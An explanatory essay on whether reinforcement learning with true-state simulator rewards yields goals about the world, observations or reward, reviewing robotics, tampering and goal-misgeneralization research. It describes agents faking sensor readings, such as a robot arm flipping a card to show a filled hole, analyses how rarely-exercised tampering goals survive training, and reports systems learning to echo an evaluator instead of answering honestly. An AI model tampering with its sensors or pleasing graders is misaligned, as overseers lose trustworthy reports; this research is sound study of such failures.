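# Does training on true-state rewards give an AI goals about the world or about its observations?

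## What does it mean to reward an agent on the true state of a simulation?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers often do this in a simulator, software that imitates a physical world, because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to damage. A simulator also stores the exact position of every object, so the reward can depend on the true state of the simulated world instead of on sensor readings. The trained program, however, usually acts on sensor data alone. It might therefore come to aim for the outcome itself, or only for the sensor readings that accompanied it.

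The running example is a robot arm that must push a block into a hole in a table, with a camera pointed down at the hole. The *state* is everything that is true in the simulation at a given moment, such as the block's coordinates, the angles of the arm's joints, and whether anything covers the lens. The *observation* is the sensor output, here the camera image. An *action* is a command to the motors, and the *policy* is the trained network that uses the observations so far to choose the next action. The reward is 1 when the simulator's coordinates place the block in the hole and 0 otherwise. This is a *true-state reward*, and no change to a sensor can alter it. If the arm held a picture of a filled hole in front of the lens, the image would change but the reward would stay at 0.

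The standard mathematics of partially observable problems has long distinguished what earns reward from what the agent can see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe these problems with six components: a set of states; a set of actions; a function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′; a reward R(s, a); a set of observations; and a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The reward depends on the actual state and the action, but the agent receives only the observation o.

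Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a typical method, the policy makes many attempts, and the algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make an action more probable if that total was higher than the predicted total.

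The policy need not receive the reward at any point in this loop. Sutton and Barto write in the *Introduction* to their reinforcement learning textbook that the environment sends the reward to the agent, but their "agent" includes the learning algorithm, and the same chapter calls the reward signal "the primary basis for altering the policy". Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training to dog breeding. If a breeder keeps selecting the dogs that sit, there will eventually be a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit as a reward. Some designs, such as the decision transformer, do take reward as an explicit input, but usually the learning algorithm uses it to update the network.

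A model could learn the goal of getting more reward even though it never sees any. A network can represent something it never receives as input if it has another way to know about it, as a language model does when it has read about its own kind of training. Ringer is therefore too quick to say that a learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward. Still, nothing in the mechanics of the update automatically makes reward the goal.

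### Rewards from simulator state in robotics

Robotics engineers separate reward from observation for practical reasons. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a block and carry it to a given point in the air. The policy received images with depth information from a camera in front of the robot. The reward was 1 if the block's true position was within a set distance of the goal position, and 0 otherwise. The full state also went to a second network, the critic, which guides the policy's updates by estimating how much reward will follow an action. Only the policy had to run on the real robot. The team randomly varied textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator. On a physical arm, the policy succeeded in five out of five attempts on each of three tasks, without training on real-world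 data.

The policy is not given the coordinates because they are often unavailable outside the simulator. A policy that depended on them would need another system to estimate them from sensors, and Pinto and colleagues note that explicitly predicting the full state from partial observations is often impossible. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on camera images and joint readings to insert a square peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, again with a critic that read the simulator's state. The policy succeeded in 82.3% of simulated attempts and 66.7% of thirty attempts on a real arm.

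Training on a physical robot requires a *sensor-based reward*, one computed from measurements that can be wrong or faked. In *PAKT* (2026), whose tasks include real peg insertion, a learned classifier gives a reward of 1 when its success score for wrist-camera images exceeds 0.85. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *SOLE-R1*, where they built a model to judge a robot's progress from video. For simulated training videos, they computed progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal. Real videos didn't include those distances, so they used the order of the frames instead. They also report that policies trained against video judges such as GPT-5 soon find behaviour that scores well without completing the task.

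*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the source of the reward matters when everything else stays fixed. A simulated robot learned to open the middle one of several drawers. Some training runs based the reward on the simulator's record of task completion, and others used Robometer, a model that scores camera frames. Success rose by 13.9 percentage points with the simulator's record and by 10.2 with Robometer. The share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points with Robometer, compared with 1.6 with the simulator's record, which is within the noise. The difference carried over to a physical arm, where the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

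So a true-state reward can avoid errors that a camera-based reward would reinforce. But in that experiment, a goal about drawers would have produced the same behaviour as a goal about images of drawers, so we can't conclude that the better-trained policies had the first goal rather than the second.

"True" here means that the reward is computed from the simulation's actual state, not that the formula captures everything the designers care about. For example, a robot that scratches the table on its way to the hole still gets a reward of 1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point by noting that a program can compute an object's distance from stored positions but needs other evidence to tell whether a surface is clean.

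### Three goals that fit the same behaviour

Suppose that training has worked and the policy reliably pushes the block into the hole. At least three descriptions of its goal fit what it does. With a *world-directed goal*, the agent aims at the block being in the hole, and ranks its options by what it expects to be true even where its sensors will show something else. With an *observation-directed goal*, it aims at the camera showing the block in the hole, and ranks options by the expected image. With a *reward-directed goal*, it aims at a high reward signal, or at the approval of whatever process issues the signal. (A trained network may also be a bundle of habits with no goal worth the name. To speak of its goal is to say that one such ranking predicts its choices across many situations.)

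*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for this problem, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. An older illustration comes from *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent gets a video feed, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. A capable agent could make a fake apricot, seize the button, or put a television screen in front of the sensor. A true-state reward removes the need for the button and for an observer who can be fooled. But it does not remove another problem the entry describes. If some sensor reading matches the desired outcome perfectly throughout training, an agent that looks successful may only have learned to optimize the reading.

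A policy that receives only images could still have goals about the world rather than its observations, because the evidence an agent uses can differ from what it aims at. A person who relies on sight may still care about things they can't see, and wouldn't be satisfied by a doctored photograph of them.

The mathematics of partial observation makes the same point exactly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the agent a *belief state* b, a summary of its history that assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

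O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

Their small example has four positions in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to those three, and each move east succeeds with probability 0.9. After it moves east once and doesn't see the goal, its beliefs over the four positions are 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east with the same observation, they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Its beliefs changed considerably between the two identical observations because the calculation also uses the agent's actions and a model of their effects.

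Such an agent can rank its options by expected reward under its beliefs, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may then seem to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the agent cannot raise its score by fooling itself, because its beliefs come from a correct model of the world and therefore equal the true probabilities.

If the arm puts a picture of a filled hole over the camera lens, the image will show a filled hole whether the block is in or out. The probability of that image, O(s′, a, o), is then the same in both cases, so seeing it does not change the agent's belief that the block is in the hole. An agent that ranks options by expected state therefore gains nothing from covering the lens. An agent that ranks them by expected image gets the image it is after, and it can use the same belief state to predict that image.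 Both calculations need only observations and past actions as input.

This shows that a policy that sees only images can have a goal about the world, but not how likely it is to have one. Kaelbling and colleagues give their agent a correct model and a reward function over states, whereas a trained network has to learn its own version of both, and training might produce something else.

We can tell the goals apart by watching what the agent does when it knows a sensor is misleading. For example, a card might hang in front of the camera lens, with an empty hole drawn on the side facing the camera and a filled hole on the back. The robot has time for one action. It can push the block into the hole, though the image will still show an empty hole, or it can turn the card over so that the image shows a filled hole, and leave the block where it is. If the agent understands all this, including where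 its reward comes from, the three goals would lead it to act as follows.

| Goal | Reward computed from the state | Reward computed from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| World-directed | pushes the block | pushes the block |
| Observation-directed | turns the card | turns the card |
| Reward-directed | pushes the block | turns the card |

An agent's behavior in the simulator is not enough to tell whether it is reward-directed or world-directed. Because the reward there follows the state, both kinds of agent act exactly alike. The difference appears only when the agent's beliefs about the reward change.

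The condition that the agent understands its situation is important because a world-directed agent that mistakes a picture for the real hole will stop work in front of it, just as an observation-directed agent would. The fault is then in its beliefs rather than its goal. If a policy's only input is images, the experimenter has to inform it through those images, for instance by letting it watch the card go up.

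An experimenter can change the belief more directly in a language model, though stating it in the prompt may not work, because models can be suspicious of such claims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that the automatic grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two. The difference in how often the copies use the style measures how far behaviour follows the grader. The method needs two copies because a shift in one copy's style could result merely from the documents mentioning that style. As a check, the team made three models that each deferred to one known authority, and the method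 identified the right authority every time on a set of short programming tasks. The method tests for reward-directed goals, and testing for observation-directed ones would require the same contrast between a sensor and the state.

### Tampering, and two separate questions

Turning the card is an example of *tampering*, which means changing the link between the state and a measurement of it. A *tampering opportunity* is a situation in which the agent could fake a reading with less effort than doing the task would take. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "tampering" more narrowly, for interference with whatever represents or communicates the agent's objective. It observes that standard simulators rule this out by assumption, because the reward reaches the learner through a channel that no action can affect. The REALab simulator removes that channel and stores the reward as the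 distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. The wider definition is more useful here because the camera plays no part in the reward in the training simulator, so a robot that turned the card there would corrupt only its own view.

Which goal a policy has when it leaves the simulator is a separate question from what it will do once its reward depends on the camera, as it must on a real table. Its later behavior depends partly on whether training continues. A *frozen policy* receives no further updates, so a camera-based reward cannot change it, and what it does with the card depends on the goal and beliefs it already has. If updates continue, each turn of the card that is scored as success is rewarded, which makes the policy more likely to turn the card again, whatever its original goal. A policy could therefore leave the simulator with a world-directed goal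 and learn to tamper afterwards. Another could have an observation-directed goal and never tamper, because pushing the block was always the easier way to get the desired camera image on its particular table.

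## Does a correct reward settle which goal is learned?

If nothing in the training simulator can come between the lens and the hole, the only way to get an image of the block in the hole is to push the block there. A world-directed policy and an observation-directed one then send the same motor commands in every episode and earn the same rewards. A more accurate reward would not distinguish them, because the reward depends only on what the arm did.

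*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that such goal-environment ambiguity can lead to *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal under new conditions and does very badly by the intended one. This can happen when the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies under all the conditions that training covers, and the training method might return any agent that performs optimally under those conditions.

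The paper's main theorems apply the result to an AI system that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator marks the answer correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest system also performs optimally, and training may produce either an honest system or one that gives the evaluator's answers. A correct reward therefore leaves the intended goal possible but does not guarantee that the system learns it.

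These theorems show what may happen, but not how often. They assume a training method that doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well, whereas real methods favor some over others. A method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its *inductive bias*. This bias determines which goal the agent learns when the reward doesn't.

A correct reward also leaves open whether an AI learns a goal about the world or about the reward itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that is given a large reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the reward being sent, and "no observation can refute that". Their agent forms hypotheses about its reward, which a trained policy need not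 do. But the essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption, by treating training as selection on behaviour. An AI that wants reward for its own sake and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can both show the behaviour that training selects for.

### What faking the image costs

World-directed and observation-directed policies can earn different rewards once the simulator allows faking. Suppose that every step costs 0.01, that pushing the block into the hole takes ten steps, and that the push succeeds 90% of the time. Leaving out discounting, honest work has an expected return of

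0.9 × 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.8.

In a fraction q of the episodes, a picture of a filled hole lies within reach, and holding it in front of the lens takes two steps. This earns no true reward, so the return is 0 − 2 × 0.01 = −0.02. A policy that aims at the image will still prefer the picture, which takes eight fewer steps and never fails. It fakes the image whenever it can and pushes the block otherwise, for an average return of

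(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × (−0.02) = 0.8 − 0.82q.

A world-directed policy earns 0.8 in every kind of episode, so the observation-directed policy earns 0.82q less on average. The difference is zero at q = 0 and 0.0082, or about 1% of the return, at q = 0.01.

The difference is hard to see in average returns. An honest attempt returns 0.9 if it succeeds and −0.1 if it fails, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone comparing the two policies by their average returns would need roughly 11,000 episodes of each before the difference reached two standard errors. But the training algorithm compares the return from each action with the return it predicted. When the arm holds up the picture, the return falls 0.82 short of the prediction, and the update makes that action less likely in similar situations. The other 99% of episodes have no such shortfall.

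The loss therefore occurs only in episodes where tampering is possible and the policy tries it. If tampering is possible in a fraction q of episodes and the policy tries it in a fraction p of those, the average loss is 0.82pq. If p and q are both 0.01, a million episodes would contain 10,000 opportunities to tamper and about 100 attempts.

This makes it important that the policy explores, trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A policy that aims at the image and understands the trick will use the picture at nearly every opportunity, and training will soon discourage it. A policy that aims at the image but has never discovered what a picture can do will leave the picture alone and lose no reward. It can keep its goal after leaving the simulator and discover the trick later. Even when training penalizes an attempt, the policy may learn only a narrow lesson, because "get the image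 without using that picture" fits the new data as well as "get the block into the hole" does. More varied opportunities would rule out more of these goals, but only if the policy takes those opportunities.

A wrong goal can survive training if the episodes that reveal it are rare enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a condition for this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. A policy with the wrong goal can lose at most 1 in each episode where the goals conflict. If the fraction of such episodes is at most ε, the policies within tolerance include one that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after training. For the robot, the condition is 0.82q ≤ ε, so when ε is 0.01, the observation-directed policy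 is within tolerance for q up to about 0.012.

The team also trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, varying the share of mazes that separated the intended goal from a proxy. In the first kind, the mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training on randomly drawn mazes, it learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. The threshold was similar in a game where the mouse collected keys to open chests. Where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough, and in an earlier experiment with the video game CoinRun, 2% was enough. So an AI can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and a few training episodes separate that goal from the intended one. However, corners, dishes and cheese are all parts of the world, so we can't infer from these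 thresholds whether networks are more likely to learn goals about images than about blocks.

### The same reward, written in terms of histories

A policy that sees only images can have a goal about the world, but a reward based on states might only be able to teach it to aim at something it sees. This objection is based on an exact result, which also shows the objection's limits.

Let h be the agent's history, meaning all its observations and actions so far. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give the name *history reward* to the expected reward under a correct belief state. For a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, this is

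r̄(h) = E[r(S) | h] = Σₛ P(s | h) r(s).

If the history makes it 90% likely that the block is in the hole, the history reward is 0.9. For any policy, the expected true reward at a given time step is

E[r(S)] = Σₕ P(h) Σₛ P(s | h) r(s) = Σₕ P(h) r̄(h) = E[r̄(h)].

Adding up the discounted rewards over all time steps shows that every policy has the same expected return under the state reward as under the history reward.

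The derivation depends on P(s | h) being the same for every policy, since otherwise r̄ would change with the policy. We can check this by writing the joint probability of a state and a history as a product of the policy's probabilities of choosing each action, given the history up to that point, and the simulator's probabilities for how the state changes and what the sensors show. The policy's factors depend only on the history, so they are the same for every state s and cancel when we divide by P(h), leaving only the simulator's factors.

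Training on the block's coordinates therefore ranks policies exactly as training on r̄ would. Baisero and Amato write that "from the agent's perspective" the history reward is the reward function of the problem. Using a critic that receives the state does not change this ranking. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that adding any signal derived from the state to the critic's history input leaves the expected policy update unchanged. For a given history, the correct values for this critic average to the correct value for a critic that receives only the history. The signal mainly affects how noisy the updates are.

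Pinto and colleagues trained their robot with a critic that read the state but not the history. Baisero and Amato show that such a critic can bias the policy updates, because the state does not generally record what the agent has already seen. They add that the bias matters less in Pinto's tasks, where each image showed virtually the whole workspace. In any case, the bias is an error in estimating future reward, and there is no evident reason why it would push the policy towards goals about the world.

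The equivalence does not settle the question in favour of observation-directed goals, because r̄, like the belief state, depends on the agent's own actions as well as its images. If the camera shows an empty hole and the arm then holds the picture in front of the lens, r̄ is 0, although a reward based on the final image alone would be 1. An agent that aimed at r̄ would therefore gain nothing by holding up the picture.

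Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that basing reward on the agent's history can remove the incentive to tamper with observations, provided some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In their example, an agent on a grid is rewarded for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile. If the reward depends only on the latest observation, the agent gets more reward by doing this. A history-based reward can instead reward the agent only while it has followed the reliable policy, which on this grid is to step up, step right and stop.

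They concede that such a reward has little practical use, since anyone able to write it could usually program the policy directly. A true-state reward avoids this problem because the engineers don't have to write r̄ down. Rewarding the agent according to the simulator's state gives the same result on average.

### When a sensor fails in a new way

The history reward depends on how cameras behave in the training simulator, because P(s | h) comes from the simulator's probabilities. A world-directed agent uses its current beliefs about cameras instead. Those beliefs match the simulator's probabilities during training if the agent has learned the simulator well, but the two can differ afterwards.

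Suppose the simulated camera always shows a filled hole when the block is in, and shows one by mistake 1% of the time when it is out. After a push that succeeds 90% of the time, followed by an image of a filled hole, the history reward is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999.

Now the robot works at a real table and learns that its camera froze before the push, showing an old image of a filled hole. This never happened in the simulator. The image would look the same whether or not the push worked, so a world-directed agent lowers its estimate of the probability that the hole is filled to 0.9, the success rate of the push.

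The difference affects what the robot does next. Suppose it can feel for the block with its gripper for a penalty of 0.01 and, if the hole is empty, make another attempt worth 0.8. The world-directed agent puts the chance of an empty hole at 0.1, so it values checking at 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.07 and checks. An agent that kept using the simulator's formula would put that chance at about 0.001. It would expect checking to gain it less than 0.001, which is smaller than the penalty, so it would stop work.

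An agent of this second kind could pass a test with the picture if pictures had appeared in the simulator, because r̄ already accounts for them. To tell it apart from a world-directed agent, a test must include a kind of sensor failure that did not occur in training.

A real robot would have to learn of the failure through its own history, for instance by passing its arm under the camera and finding that the image doesn't change. If the simulator never produces such a history, then P(h) is zero and the formula for r̄ gives 0/0, so training leaves the reward for that history undefined. The policy's behaviour then depends on how the network extends what it learned. The policy might keep the goal about the block and revise its beliefs about the camera, or it might go on reading images as before. Both extensions match r̄ on every history that occurred in training.

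*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a system that makes the first kind of extension. The system answers questions about the weather using one station's reports. Then the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system's answers are scored against a second station's measurements, it will stop repeating the report and estimate the wind from how often it is usually windy or from the other measurements. But the system adapts optimally to any change by definition, so the example shows what adapting would look like without showing that training produces it.

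A designer could also try to build the goal in directly. In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility depends on a variable in that model that it must infer because it can't observe it directly. Hibbard proves that in one small environment this agent will not manipulate its observations, even though it has an action that would let it. The designer has to specify which variable counts, and Hibbard acknowledges that this specification is a prior assumption about the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator, engineers also specify a variable when they write the reward, but nothing requires the network to represent that variable or aim at it.

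### Rewards the agent cannot check

So far the simulator has supplied the reward. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) asks what an agent can learn when nobody supplies the reward and the agent cannot perceive it directly. People often care about outcomes they cannot perceive directly. One of Kosoy's examples is a donor in Dominica who pays to save a life in Africa and may never see the result.

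Kosoy first shows that learning is impossible in general. The proof uses an environment with three states, worth 0, ½ and 1. The agent starts in the middle state and has two actions. One always leads to the state worth 1 and the other to the state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which, and every observation is identical. An example is a robot with a dead camera and two buttons, one that drops a block into a hole and one that pops it out. The robot knows what each outcome is worth and can undo any mistake by pressing the other button, but it can't learn which button is better, however many times it presses them.

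Kosoy measures the failure by *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it would if it knew the environment from the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the informed agent gets ½ + γ/(1 − γ) = 9.5. An agent that considers both arrangements equally likely expects ½ at every step whatever it does, for a total of 5, and experience never reduces the shortfall.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history does not help. That value is ½ for every history, so all policies look equally good. As in the derivation above, the substitution leaves each policy's expected return unchanged. But it reduces the regret to zero, because the informed agent would now also score only 5, and this makes it look as if there were nothing to learn.

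According to Kosoy, the problem is that no experiment could tell the states worth 0 and 1 apart. Kosoy therefore redefines a state by the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Two states with the same probabilities count as one and must have the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously and respect mixtures, so that an even chance of two states is worth the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, there is an experiment that is certain to end eventually and gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average.

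The agent doesn't need to run the experiment often, and running it may even be harmful. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins the shape. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep it closed and make paperclips it can't see.

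Kosoy's positive result needs further assumptions. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in but does not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight when it can see their colours but does not know which metal is heavier until it weighs them. The experiment must have a bounded expected length, and no mistake may be irreversible. Under these conditions, the average regret per step falls to zero as γ approaches 1, roughly in proportion to the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* also discusses allowing wholly unobservable rewards by asking only that the agent do as well as possible on average under its initial beliefs, but this guarantees nothing in any particular environment.

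In a simulator, however, the learning algorithm can read the reward from the state even though the policy can't. In a simulated version of the two-button task, one button would be followed by a reward of 1 and the other by 0. After a few trials, the policy would press the right button without ever having observed its effect, because the updates supply the information that the observations lack. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) studies the broader case where training reveals the hidden states after the fact, and finds that this can make learning under partial observability efficient. But the advantage depends on the method. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) shows that the standard combination of a history-reading policy and a state-reading critic can still need a number of samples that grows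 faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

Trained this way, the policy learns which button worked in the simulator. If the buttons are swapped on the real machine, a frozen policy will press the wrong one indefinitely, and nothing it observes will reveal the mistake. If the simulator swaps the buttons at random between episodes, each earns ½ on average and the policy learns no preference. To do well in both arrangements, the policy needs an observation that distinguishes them, such as a brief look through a working camera. Kosoy's requirement therefore applies again whenever the real world may differ from the simulated one, because the agent needs a way to gather its own evidence about the outcome.

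The block-pushing robot can meet that requirement, since it can feel inside the hole when its camera fails. But if the camera never failed in the simulator, feeling inside the hole never increased the true-state reward, so training would not have taught the policy to do it.

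## What have experiments on misgeneralized goals found?

Experiments on goal misgeneralization train an agent in settings where the intended goal always coincides with a substitute, such as a place or a colour, then test it in settings where the two no longer coincide. In the original experiments with simulated agents, a game program computed the reward from its own record of the game, and the agent saw only a picture or grid drawn from that record. These were true-state rewards, so a faked or faulty reward cannot explain the wrong goals the agents acquired.

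### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for touching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

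An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. On 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the program got it 55.50% of the time. The agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

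In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that making the moved coin invisible barely changed their agent's reward. But the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may still have influenced those agents somewhat.

The agent could also have been heading for the end wall, rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The critic's estimates, however, were highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic learned different things in the same training run, even though the reward was correct.

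The team's second game was a cheese maze like the one that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used later. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. The mouse still relied on the corner when the cheese's position in training varied within a small region around the corner.

In the third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this wrong goal as a reward for collecting keys as well as opening chests. An agent with that goal behaves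 almost as intended in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, but takes long detours in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests.

Saying that these agents have goals requires a way to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has broken down. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: a mixture of policies that each head for some goal, and a mixture of simple devices that react to whatever is in front of them. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. When they checked the definition on scripted paths through a grid, they found a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed policy, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation is impractical for large games, so the descriptions of the CoinRun and maze agents are based on watching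 their behavior.

### Shields, trees and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found that agents can pursue wrong goals when only the episode length changes between training and testing. In one of their grid games, the agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Some agents were trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

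In a second grid game, the agent gets +1 for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent began by acting at random and rarely cut anything, so every improvement in its chopping increased its reward. It became good enough at chopping to destroy the whole forest in most copies of the game, and then got almost no reward for a long time. Training continued throughout, and the agent eventually learned to leave the last six trees or so standing.

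Shah and colleagues think the agent's goal in the first stage was to chop as fast as possible. But an agent that wanted the most wood in the long run would have done the same if it had not yet learned how trees grow back, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent had a wrong goal or a wrong belief about the forest.

Their most informative case for this question was not designed to fail. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. When the team substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a very bad order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

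This agent's observations included its past rewards. A capable agent with a reward-directed goal would have noticed the penalties and stopped following. So making the reward visible was not enough to make reward the agent's goal. But the agent might have wanted reward and still lacked the habit of checking it when a partner was present, because the partner had always been right until then. The designers also trained the network to predict the partner's relative position, which probably made following the partner easier to learn as a goal.

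### Colour, shape and chance

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked its path to the gem. If the designers had meant the agent to find lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

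Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation for this result, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. The program shrank each image before the network received it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. Most of the first 100 agents they trained on a yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many agents chose the line when it was green.

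The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in the red and green grids and low in the blue one, so a network can find a yellow line by using either red or green. An agent that relies on the green grid will treat a green line much like its target, while an agent that relies on the red grid will choose the yellow gem over the green line. With a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. How strongly an agent preferred one line to the other accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

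These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training mazes. Among another 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. The same reward and training procedure can therefore produce different goals by chance, and a few training runs may miss the unusual ones.

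### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one can predict an agent's choices from what it was trained on. The agent moves through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, which it sees as images of 128 by 128 pixels. It earns 1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, and loses 0.1 on every other step. The program checks the agent's position in the grid, so this too is a true-state reward.

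Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve objects, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then copied each agent and trained each copy further on one of eight objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. Agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze brought the total to 298. The tests added a fourth colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

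Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, yet they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as in the rating of chess players, so that the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

The scores, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over all the agents.

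Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow-line maze had suggested. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, but the agent trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Brown and Young attribute the general pattern to a known bias of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. But the networks that went by colour in the earlier maze were also convolutional, so the bias alone does not determine which feature an agent pursues.

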